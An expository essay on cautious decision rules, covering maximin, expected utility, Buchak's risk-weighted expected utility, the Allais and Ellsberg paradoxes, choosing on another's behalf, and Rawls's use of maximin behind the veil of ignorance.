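# Maximin reasoning and risk aversion as grounds for caution

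## Choice when the outcome is not known

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose among several options, often without knowing what each will lead to. Part of it concerns when a person has good reason to give up a chance of a better result in order to avoid a worse one. The best-known cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Statisticians developed the rule in the mid-twentieth century, and the American philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he imagines people choosing the principles of their own society without knowing who they will be in it. People usually choose cautiously because they dislike risk or because the risk would fall on somebody else, rather than because they follow such a rule.

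A small table is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 5 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 |

The columns are states, ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control. Exactly one is actual, and she does not know which. An outcome is what she gets from an option in a given state. Option A leads to the same outcome in both states, while B leads to a very good outcome in one and a very bad outcome in the other. The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the person who receives it, not sums of money. For someone to whom the first £5,000 matters more than the second, £10,000 has less than twice the utility of £5,000.

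One way to assign utilities to outcomes uses lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1. To place Bangkok on this scale, we find the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that she would consider exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok gets 0.75. This method assumes that she values a lottery at its average utility. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, she will require a higher chance of Cardiff, so Bangkok will get a higher number that partly reflects her dislike of risk. To keep the two separate, utility has to mean the value of the outcome alone. Her risk attitude is then how much weight she gives to worse outcomes relative to better ones, apart from how likely and how valuable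 they are.

### Risk, uncertainty and expected utility

Whether B is worth choosing seems to depend on how likely state 1 is, which the chooser can sometimes tell and sometimes cannot. The economist Frank Knight gave these two situations the names still used today. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that a person can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind she cannot. A choice is made under risk when the chooser can give probabilities to the possible outcomes, and under uncertainty when she can give none, or none that she can rely on.

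Real cases often lie between risk and uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge how well they were collected and whether they apply to this mountain on this day. She faces a risk if she trusts the probability she arrives at, and something closer to uncertainty if she has no confidence in it.

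For choices under risk the orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility. The chooser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Let p be the probability of state 1. Option A has an expected utility of 5 whatever p is, and option B has an expected utility of 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p. She should therefore take B if p is greater than 1/2 and A if p is less than 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, the two options have equal expected utility.

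The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a fuller example in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). A person has a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and could leave it for a start-up. There is a 20 percent chance that the company fails and she scrapes by (utility 1), a 50 percent chance that she pays her bills but works long, boring hours (4), a 29 percent chance that she does very well (6) and a 1 percent chance that she is spectacularly successful (7). The expected utility of leaving is 0.2 + 2 + 1.74 + 0.07 = 4.01, slightly more than the 4 from staying, so she should quit if she maximises expected utility.

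Many decision theorists would deny that a person ever lacks probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among options meet a set of consistency conditions, those preferences determine a single set of probabilities. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry evidently thinks rain is more likely. On this view the mountaineer has probabilities even without statistics, because she has preferences. But the theorem shows only that her probabilities are consistent with one another. Two mountaineers could both satisfy Savage's conditions while one gives a storm a 5 percent chance and the other 60, and if neither has any real evidence, it is hard to see why either should stake her life on her own figure. Much of the dispute over maximin is about what a person should do in that position.

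### Maximin and the equal-probability rule

A person who follows maximin does not use the figure. In the table, A's worst outcome is 5 and B's is 0, so she takes A. In Buchak's example she keeps her job, because 4 is better than 1. She needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, not proper utilities. This makes the rule easy to apply and also shows how extreme it is. She would still take A if B's good outcome rose from 10 to 10,000, or if she learned that state 1 was 99 percent likely.

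The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing what share of the units is defective. She would accept the lot if the share were below some threshold and reject it otherwise, but checking every unit costs too much, so she must decide from a sample. For each possible share of defectives, Wald works out the average loss that a given procedure would bring, including the cost of inspection. (He calls this average loss the "risk" of the procedure, which is not Knight's sense of the word.) If the inspector knew beforehand how probable each share was, she could average over all of them and use the procedure with the smallest average loss. But Wald thought that in many problems experimenters have no grounds for supposing that such prior probabilities exist,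 and that where they do exist, experimenters usually do not know them. For these cases he thought it reasonable to choose the procedure whose largest average loss, across all the possible shares, is smallest. Wald called this rule minimax because he counted losses, and the same rule is called maximin when outcomes are counted as gains.

Wald dated the basic ideas to a paper of his from 1939. By 1945 he had connected them with John von Neumann's theory of games and could describe the inspector as a player against Nature. Nature picks the true state, the inspector picks a procedure, and whatever one gains the other loses. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the inspector to lose, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the inspector cannot know Nature's choice. Many later critics have found this defence too weak, but the rule still spread. Sniedovich,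 in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, credits it with a vital role in many disciplines since the 1940s.

One of Wald's results makes maximin look closer to orthodox theory. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax procedure is also the best procedure for someone who assigns the least favourable probabilities to the states. The table gives a simple example. If state 1 has a probability of one half or less, A gives the best available average, which is 5. So a person who chooses A may be following maximin, or she may be maximising expected utility and think state 2 more likely, and an observer cannot tell which from her choice alone.

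A chooser with no reason to think one state more likely than another can instead treat all states as equally likely and maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives this rule's traditional name, the principle of insufficient reason, and attributes the rule to orthodox Bayesian decision theory, which assigns a probability to every unknown. Under this rule, A and B in the table tie with an expected utility of 5. If B's good outcome were 11, its expected utility would be 5.5 and the rule would select B, while maximin would still select A.

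The equal-probability rule is also awkward, because its result depends on how the chooser divides up the states. Suppose she notices that state 1 covers two possibilities, 1a and 1b, and that B yields 10 in both. With three states at one third each, B averages about 6.7 and easily beats A, although she has learned nothing about the world. Maximin avoids this problem because splitting a state doesn't change the worst outcome. Neither rule is obviously the right response to ignorance. A chooser who uses maximin ignores whatever she knows about likelihoods, while one who uses the equal-probability rule acts on probabilities that she has, in a sense, made up.

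### The original position

Rawls took this problem from statistics and put it at the centre of political philosophy. In his thought experiment, the original position, a group of people called the parties agree on the basic principles of justice for the society they will live in. They choose behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the original position, no party knows her class, wealth, race, gender, talents or intelligence, her religious and moral convictions, or what she wants from life. She also doesn't know how she feels about taking risks. The parties know nothing of their society's history or level of wealth, but they do know general facts of economics, psychology and the other sciences. They also know that whatever their aims turn out to be, they will need what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income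 and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. In his later writings, Rawls describes the parties as trustees, each choosing for a citizen. The veil is meant to make the agreement fair, since nobody can tailor principles to her own advantage without knowing what it is. Rawls does not let the parties assign probabilities to ending up in one social position or another, whereas the economist John Harsanyi, who developed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, has each person assume an equal chance of being anyone.

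### Three grounds for the same cautious choice

Someone may take option A because of her own attitude to risk, because she is choosing for other people and does not know their attitudes to risk, or because she has no probabilities to work with.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient with a life-threatening condition who must choose between two treatments. With one, she loses two years of life for certain. With the other, she has a 10 percent chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses none. Each year is worth the same to her. She would lose 1.8 years on average with the gamble, slightly less than with the safe treatment, yet many people would choose the safe treatment and nobody would think them foolish. The probabilities are known and the life at stake is her own, so the choice depends on her attitude to risk, specifically how heavily she weighs the loss of 18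 years. Decision theorists can express this attitude with a risk function that adjusts the weight of each probability. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, is a related attitude of the chooser.

Buchak gives an example of taking a risk on someone else's behalf. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would bring great relief for a spasm but intense pain for a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. A person could reasonably choose either for himself. But Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know how the acquaintance feels about such gambles should choose ice for him, even if they would have used heat on their own shoulder. The chooser again knows the probabilities but doesn't know the other person's attitude to risk.

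Wald's inspection problem can be adapted to show a choice with missing probabilities. A shopkeeper can buy a crate of phone chargers at a good price from an unknown supplier. She is happy to take chances, and would buy at once if she knew that one charger in fifty was faulty. But she has no idea whether it is one in fifty or one in two, and she cannot test them before the offer closes. She turns the crate down because she does not know the odds, not because she dislikes risk or has to guess at someone else's attitude to it, since the money is her own.

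People who choose only for themselves owe nobody an explanation, so it hardly matters which of these grounds they have. It matters a great deal when the consequences fall on others, because the answer a chooser can give them is different for each of the three grounds. Suppose the chooser took option A for a friend, state 1 came about, and the friend wants to know why he has 5 when he could have had 10.

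"I don't like risk" is a true but weak answer, because the 10 was the friend's and he may like risk very much. The answer is good enough only if a person who chooses for others is free to apply her own attitude to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* sets out this view and two others. On the second, she must apply a particular attitude, whatever she or the friend may feel. On the third, she must defer to the friend's attitude, or to her best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

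"I didn't know whether you would accept the risk" is a better answer because it is about her friend. She can't give it if he told her last week that he would always go for the 10. "Nobody could say how likely state 1 was" is about neither of them, so evidence about the states would weaken it, but asking him about his feelings would not. Someone who wants to argue a cautious chooser out of her caution therefore has to know her reason for it, because evidence about attitudes to risk doesn't address a lack of probabilities, or the reverse. She may also have more than one reason. If she acquires good probabilities, she may still not know whether her friend would accept the risk.

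Choosing without knowing the outcome is harder when the choice must be justified to many people. Contractualists hold that the rules people live by must be justifiable to each person, but they disagree about whether to justify the gamble as it looked beforehand or the outcome each person ended up with. If it is the gamble, they must also settle whether each person's own attitude to risk counts.

The grounds also differ in how much caution they can support. Buchak justifies the helper's use of ice by appealing to what "no one could fault us for", but she thinks the helper should use heat if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely. A helper who followed maximin would still use ice, because intense pain would still be possible.

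## Caution that comes from the chooser's own attitude to risk

A person who ices her own shoulder doesn't have to guess what anyone else would accept, but she may still want to know whether her caution is reasonable and how much would be too much. Decision theorists describe such a person in several ways. Extra benefits may matter less to her the more she already has, she may give extra weight to bad outcomes, or she may dislike betting when she doesn't know the odds. In each description, her caution can range from mild to extreme, and maximin is the extreme case.

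### Diminishing marginal utility

The most familiar explanation of caution about money is that an extra pound matters less to a person as she gets richer, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Losing £50 would lower her utility by more than winning £50 would raise it, so she maximises expected utility by refusing an even bet on £50.

Economists often use a family of curves with constant relative risk aversion, in which the utility of a sum x is

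u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln x when γ = 1

The coefficient γ sets how quickly extra money loses value to her as her wealth grows. If her wealth doubles, an extra pound keeps all its value at a coefficient of 0, half at 1, a quarter at 2 and about a thousandth at 10. "Relative" means that only proportions matter, so multiplying every sum in a choice by ten doesn't change what she chooses.

Suppose she has an even chance of ending up with 100 or 25, in thousands of pounds. With a coefficient of 2, the formula becomes u(x) = −1/x, so the two outcomes have utilities of −0.01 and −0.04. Their average is −0.025, which is the utility of 40, so she would consider a certain £40,000 exactly as good as the gamble. The same method gives the other figures.

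| Coefficient γ | Sure sum judged equally good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 10 | about 27 |
| 100 | about 25.2 |

As the coefficient grows, the sure sum tends to 25, the worst outcome, so maximin is the limit of this series. But a very cautious person in the series differs from someone who follows maximin because she considers probabilities. If the chance of 25 fell from one half to one in a million, a person with a coefficient of 10 would value the gamble at about 97, while someone who follows maximin would still value it at 25.

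When the formula's coefficient is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any chance of ending up with nothing makes a gamble worse than any sure sum. A moderately cautious person would then follow maximin whenever total ruin was possible. This is probably a flaw in the formula rather than a truth about ruin, since cautious people accept a tiny risk of losing everything whenever they cross a road.

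A curved utility function may also be the wrong explanation of someone's caution. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak imagines two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk having nothing. An economist who sees only their choices, and assumes that both maximise expected utility, has to explain both choices with a flattening utility curve, and so wrongly concludes that Bob, like Alice, values the second $50 less than the first.

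The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a person maximises expected utility and would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or win $110 however rich she was, she must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any amount. To refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, she must value an extra dollar at least one eleventh less each time she becomes $210 richer. By the time she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was to her, so even an enormous prize adds very little utility.

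Few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but Rabin's argument also works under a weaker assumption. Suppose a person refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. Buchak reports that, if she has $340,000, she must then also refuse an even chance to lose $4,000 or win $635,670. Many people dislike small bets, but hardly anyone would refuse that large one. Diminishing marginal utility explains much of people's caution about large sums, but something else must explain the rest.

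### Risk-weighted expected utility

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets with pay-offs in units of utility. The first is an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1. The second is an even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001. The third is a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million, and otherwise a loss of 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5. Because the pay-offs already measure what the outcomes are worth, the shape of a utility curve can't explain a preference for one bet over another. Anyone who prefers the first bet is responding to how the outcomes are spread.

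Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this response separately. It starts from an unusual way to calculate ordinary expected utility. This method ranks the outcomes from worst to best and counts the utility of the worst one in full, because the chooser is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, multiplied by the probability of getting at least the better outcome. In the start-up example, she is sure of a utility of 1, and has an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of at least another 2 and a 1 percent chance of a final 1. The total is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, as before.

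In Buchak's theory the chooser may give each step more or less weight than its probability:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, Pᵢ is the probability of getting outcome i or a better one, and r is the risk function. Buchak places only a few limits on r. An impossible benefit gets no weight and a certain one gets full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The function must also never fall as the probability rises, since nobody should prefer a worse chance of the same benefit.

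The table gives the weight of each step in the start-up example for several risk functions.

| Step | Chance | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 2 more | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 more | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Value of the start-up** | | **4.01** | **3.10** | **4.88** | **1** |

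The safe job is worth 4 under every one of these functions, because a certain outcome keeps its full value. A person with r(p) = p maximises expected utility and leaves by a narrow margin. With r(p) = √p, which favours the better outcomes, she leaves by a wider margin, and with r(p) = p² she stays. The two options are so close in expected utility that even the slight caution of r(p) = p^1.01 would keep her in the safe job.

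Under this theory, a risk-averse person has a convex risk function, which gets steeper as the probability rises. Each extra percentage point of probability then counts for more the more likely the benefit already is. A review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example that a 20 percent chance of a million dollars may count more than twice as much as a 10 percent chance. With r(p) = p², the 20 percent chance counts four times as much.

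A risk function of p² can explain Bob's choice. If each extra dollar is worth the same to him however much he has, he values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25, so he takes the $50. His choices can still look like those of someone with a curved utility function. For example, he would value an even chance of $100 or $25 at $43.75, and so would a person with r(p) = p and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 1.6. An observer would have to see both people make a wider range of choices to tell them apart.

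Maximin is an extreme case here too. Its risk function is 0 for every probability below 1 and jumps to 1 at certainty, so a benefit with a 99.9 percent chance gets no weight. Buchak leaves open whether a risk function must be continuous and whether it must always rise with probability. Either requirement would exclude maximin from her theory.

Ordinary caution is far from this extreme, particularly when disaster is possible but unlikely. With r(p) = p², a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about twice its probability, and a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about two in a million. Someone this cautious will turn down the start-up, but she will still take a small risk of disaster if the benefit is more than about twice what an expected-utility maximiser would require.

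Two people can value sums of money in the same way and agree on every probability, yet still disagree about whether to secure something decent or keep open the chance of something excellent. On the orthodox view, both should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Buchak defends the theory by arguing that each person may settle the question for herself, as part of deciding how to pursue her aims. The risk function represents her answer, not a belief that things will go badly or a desire to avoid risk as such. Buchak also suggests thinking of the risk function in terms of fairness among a person's possible future selves, some of whom will be worse off than others.

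Defenders of choosing the option with the best average outcome used to reply that people who choose this way do better in the long run. That is a good reply to someone who makes the same small bet every day, but it has less force against someone deciding once whether to give up her job for a start-up, because she will not try enough start-ups in her lifetime for her results to average out.

### The Allais choices and the sure-thing principle

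The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it allows choices that many decision theorists regard as inconsistent. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles where most people choose this way. Each gamble can be played by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
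| Gamble 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, since a 10 percent chance of five million seems better than an 11 percent chance of one million. Most also prefer gamble 4, which is a certain million, to gamble 3.

No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. To prefer gamble 1, a person must value a 10 percent chance of $5 million plus a 1 percent chance of nothing above an 11 percent chance of $1 million. To prefer gamble 4, she must rank the two the other way round. The remaining 89 percent doesn't affect either comparison, because the last column is the same within each pair.

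Savage's sure-thing principle generalizes this idea. If two options have the same outcome in some set of states, a person's preference between them should depend only on the other states. Without the last column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. Anyone who chooses gamble 1 over gamble 2 should therefore choose gamble 3 over gamble 4.

A person with a convex risk function can take gambles 1 and 4. Suppose her utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and her risk function is p². Gamble 1 is then worth 0.02 and gamble 2 about 0.012, while gamble 3 is worth about 0.99 and gamble 4 exactly 1. The difference comes from ticket 1, which adds only 0.0021 to the weight in the first pair, where it raises her chance of at least $1 million from 10 percent to 11, but adds 0.0199 in the second, where it raises that chance from 99 percent to 100.

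Buchak thinks there is nothing confused about this. Her imagined chooser, Maurice, notices that gambles 1 and 2 have the same minimum, so he compares their prizes. Gamble 4 has a far higher minimum than gamble 3, and to him the chance of more money does not make up for the chance of getting nothing. The last column matters because it determines whether a guarantee is available. Someone who insists on covering it is assuming the point in dispute, that guarantees have no special importance.

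The objection is harder to answer when a choice comes in stages. Suppose the chooser faces gambles 3 and 4, and before she commits herself she learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven. She now has to choose between a million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. With the same utilities and risk function, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², about 1.65, so she takes it. Yet before the news she preferred gamble 4, and she could have predicted that this news would change her mind. She therefore has a reason to bind herself in advance or to avoid hearing the news, which is strange when the information is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) cites a general proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who does not maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or give up judging choices by their consequences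 alone.

Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew thinks that expected utility theory can capture the cautious person's preferences. One way to try this is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Ending up with nothing in gamble 3 includes the regret of having passed up a certain million, so it is worse than ending up with nothing in gamble 1. This description is fair if regret really motivates her. But if a theorist may add such a difference whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the sure-thing principle no longer rules anything out. Briggs objects that the cautious person loses a useful way to simplify her decisions, since she can no longer ignore states in which her options have the same outcome. Buchak holds that neither argument succeeds, though she grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

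Another doubt is about what counts as an outcome. A million dollars is worth more or less depending on the winner's health, family and luck, so gamble 4 is really a gamble over ways the rest of her life might go. It then guarantees much less than it seemed to, and it is not obvious that a convex risk function still favours it. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers critics of her treatment of the Allais choices. She also responds to the charge that people who follow her theory would accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

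So this kind of caution has drawbacks, mostly in choices that unfold in stages. The objection is much weaker for a single choice that a person makes once and keeps to, such as the start-up.

### Ambiguity aversion and Ellsberg's urn

A person may also be cautious because she doesn't know the odds. Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

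| Bet on | Possible chance of winning | Least favourable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices if they are maximising expected utility. They would have to think red more likely than black to make the first choice, and black more likely than red to make the second, since yellow wins either way. They prefer the two bets they choose because they know the chance of winning each.

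In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, often called maxmin expected utility, that produces this pattern. The chooser considers a set of probabilities that her information allows. For each option, she works out the expected utility under every member of the set and notes the lowest. She then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the prize has a utility of 1, the last column of the table gives the value of each bet, so she prefers a bet on "red" to one on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow".

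How cautious the rule makes her depends on the size of the set. Suppose she learns that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls. The bet on black is now worth 20/90, about 0.22, and the bet on red or yellow 50/90, about 0.56. Her preferences stay the same, but she would now switch from red to black if the prize for black were worth more than one and a half times as much to her as the prize for red, whereas before no prize would have been enough. If she learns that there are exactly 30 black balls, the set shrinks to one member and she maximises expected utility. If she has no information at all about the states, her set contains every possible probability. The lowest expected utility for any option then comes from making its worst outcome certain, so the rule becomes maximin.

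The rule is awkward because she uses different probabilities for different bets on the same urn. She judges the bet on black as if there were no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow as if all 60 were black. These cannot both be true. She can reply that she believes neither and is only asking how low each bet's chance of winning might be. The rule may still be too pessimistic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder version, in which she takes a weighted average of a bet's lowest value and its value on her best estimate. If she weights the two equally and her best estimate is 30 black balls, the bet on black is worth 1/6 and the bet on red or yellow 1/2, which still yields the common choices.

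*Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) uses a simpler example with two coins. A person knows that one coin is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, but she has no idea which. She may be exactly 50 percent confident that each coin will land heads and still pay more to bet on the fair one. According to Stefánsson, experimenters have found this ambiguity aversion in a large share of subjects in groups as different as students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

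The chooser in the coin example has a degree of belief, but she dislikes the spread of possible chances, which are 0 or 1 for the trick coin and exactly one half for the fair one. Stefánsson therefore counts ambiguity aversion as a form of risk aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also fits someone who thinks the evidence about the urn supports no single probability. That person may place the same bets as the first chooser, but because of the evidence rather than her own tastes.

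Some philosophers deny that there is any good practical reason for ambiguity aversion, and it also faces problems when plans are made in stages. If the chooser is 50 percent confident in both coins and will bet only once, it is fair to ask what she gains by paying extra. The case for caution is stronger when she has no confidence in any particular probability, because then it is unclear which expected utility she should maximise.

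### Coherent and reasonable attitudes

If people may choose their own risk functions, we need some way to criticise a bad one. Buchak distinguishes attitudes that are coherent, meaning that they fit together, from those that are reasonable, meaning that they also respond properly to what is valuable and to the evidence. Decision theorists usually mean coherence when they talk about rationality. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have her finger scratched may have consistent preferences, but we still think she has failed to see what matters. Someone who is nearly sure that a mad scientist controls her finger may also have consistent preferences, but we think she has failed to weigh the evidence.

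Buchak's example of an unreasonable attitude to risk is a woman who never drives because she might have an accident, and so misses many good things. Her risk function can meet every formal condition. She is coherent, but she is unreasonable because she gives the worst case so much weight that the others hardly count. Buchak admits that she cannot draw an exact line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, but she thinks there are clear cases on both sides and that the reasonable range is wide.

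By this standard maximin is a poor general attitude to risk. A person who followed it in everything would be worse than the woman in the example, since almost any trip out of the house could end in death. Its defenders need to point to something special about the situation, such as a complete lack of probabilities, and cannot just say that they are very cautious. But it would be strange to call a person unreasonable for being somewhat more cautious than the average requires. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite surveys, laboratory experiments and field observations as robust evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations. Anyone who says that most people are mistaken about this has the burden of argument, even though an attitude can be common without being reasonable.

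Conversely, Stefánsson leaves open that an attitude could be reasonable without being coherent in the decision theorist's strict sense. Someone who thinks that coherence requires following the sure-thing principle, but who sympathises with the person at Ellsberg's urn, could call her attitude reasonable but incoherent.

### When the loss falls on someone else

A person whose choice affects only herself needs no justification beyond a reasonable attitude to risk. She can stay in the dull job without showing that others would stay too. Buchak thinks people may set their own level of caution in such cases because they themselves will be worse off if things go badly. That reason doesn't apply when someone else would bear the loss.

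Diminishing marginal utility still applies, but the relevant utility curve is that of the person who gets the money. The chooser's own curve is no reason for caution on someone else's behalf. Suppose Alice is choosing for a friend who needs $100 for a bus ticket. She would take the sure $50 for herself, but it would be useless to him, so she should take the coin flip for him.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone choosing for another person may use her own attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, even when they are rational and well informed. A person responsible for someone else may say that she cannot risk such a bad outcome while she is in charge. Buchak thinks the chooser should follow the other person's attitude if she knows it, and use a cautious default only if she doesn't.

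*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* contains two replies to Bovens. If the chooser is worried about how guilty she would feel, she is considering what would be bad for her, and is no longer choosing purely for the other person. If instead she is free to pick her own attitude to risk, it is hard to see why a bold chooser should not have the same freedom as a cautious one.

The dispute depends partly on what an attitude to risk is. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* returns to the patient who would rather lose two years of life for certain than gamble. Suppose her doctor picks the gamble anyway, and she is lucky and loses no years of life. On Buchak's account, her caution was only a view about how to pursue her ends, so she got everything she wanted. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley think that people can value chances for their own sake, so on their account she still lost something she cared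 about.

A chooser who wants to rely on her own caution when deciding for someone else has a stronger case if Buchak is right about what risk attitudes are, though Buchak herself would have her defer. On Buchak's account, risk attitudes concern only means, so a chooser who applies her own reasonable attitude is still pursuing the other person's ends. If people instead value chances in themselves, her caution is one of her tastes, and the other person has no more reason to live with it than with her taste in restaurants. But even if she may use her own attitude, a bolder chooser may also use his, if it is equally reasonable. Her dislike of risk can excuse her for being cautious on someone else's behalf, but it cannot show that anyone else in her place would have to be cautious.

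## Rawls's argument for maximin behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls wanted a reason for caution that would hold for everyone in the original position, whatever their attitude to risk. The parties have to agree unanimously on principles of justice, and their agreement would matter little if it only reflected a timid temperament. He therefore looked for the reason in their situation, particularly in what they could lose and how little they know.

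The parties compare principles from a list, two at a time. Rawls proposes that they adopt two principles of justice together. The first guarantees every citizen the same basic liberties, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include freedom of conscience and expression, equal political liberties and the protections of the rule of law. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and limits economic inequality by the difference principle. The liberties have priority, so a society may not give up any of them for higher incomes. The main rival is the principle of average utility, which requires institutions to maximize the average well-being of citizens.

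Maximin is a rule for choosing when you don't know what will happen, while the difference principle is a rule for distributing goods, which a government could follow even if it knew exactly who would get what. The two are easy to confuse because both focus on the worst position, but a person can accept either and reject the other. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) admits that failing to explain this distinction in his earlier book was a serious fault.

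### When maximin makes sense

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, introduces the rule in §26 with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A person who follows maximin takes decision 3, because it guarantees her a gain of at least $500. The table shows how the rule works but gives no reason to prefer it to the equal-probability rule, which also selects decision 3. The average gain from decision 3 is about $633, compared with $433 for each of the others. Someone who knew the probabilities and wanted the highest average gain would choose differently only if circumstance 1 was fairly unlikely. For example, decision 2 would have the best average if the chance of circumstance 1 were below about one in five and the other two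 were equally likely.

Rawls says in the same section that maximin is not, in general, a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty. He also does not rely on Wald's idea of a hostile opponent. He remarks that the two principles of justice are those a person would choose if her enemy were to assign her place in society, but the parties have no such enemy, and he thinks they should not reason from false premises.

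Rawls borrows from the economist William Fellner three conditions under which maximin would be sensible. First, the chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities. Second, she cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures for her. Third, the options she would reject have outcomes she could hardly accept. For short, the conditions are missing probabilities, a satisfactory minimum and intolerable alternatives.

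Each condition justifies a feature of the rule that would otherwise be a defect. Suppose a walker is caught by nightfall at a fork in the path. One branch leads to a warm hut, and the other, which is unmapped, may lead to a comfortable inn or over a cliff. She has no idea how likely the cliff is, the hut is good enough for the night, and a fall would kill her, so it is sensible to compare only the worst outcome of each branch. If she needed to reach the inn to fetch a doctor, the hut would no longer be good enough, and she would have to consider how likely the cliff was.

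### The premises

In §28 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls sets out the argument in four steps:

1. If there are conditions in which it is rational to be guided by maximin when agreeing to principles of justice, then in those conditions the parties would agree to the two principles rather than to average utility.
2. There are such conditions, namely the three from Fellner.
3. The original position meets them.
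4. So the parties would agree to the two principles rather than to average utility.

The first step requires that the worst that can happen to someone under the two principles be better than the worst that can happen under average utility. Rawls provisionally assumes this and spends most of his effort on the third step.

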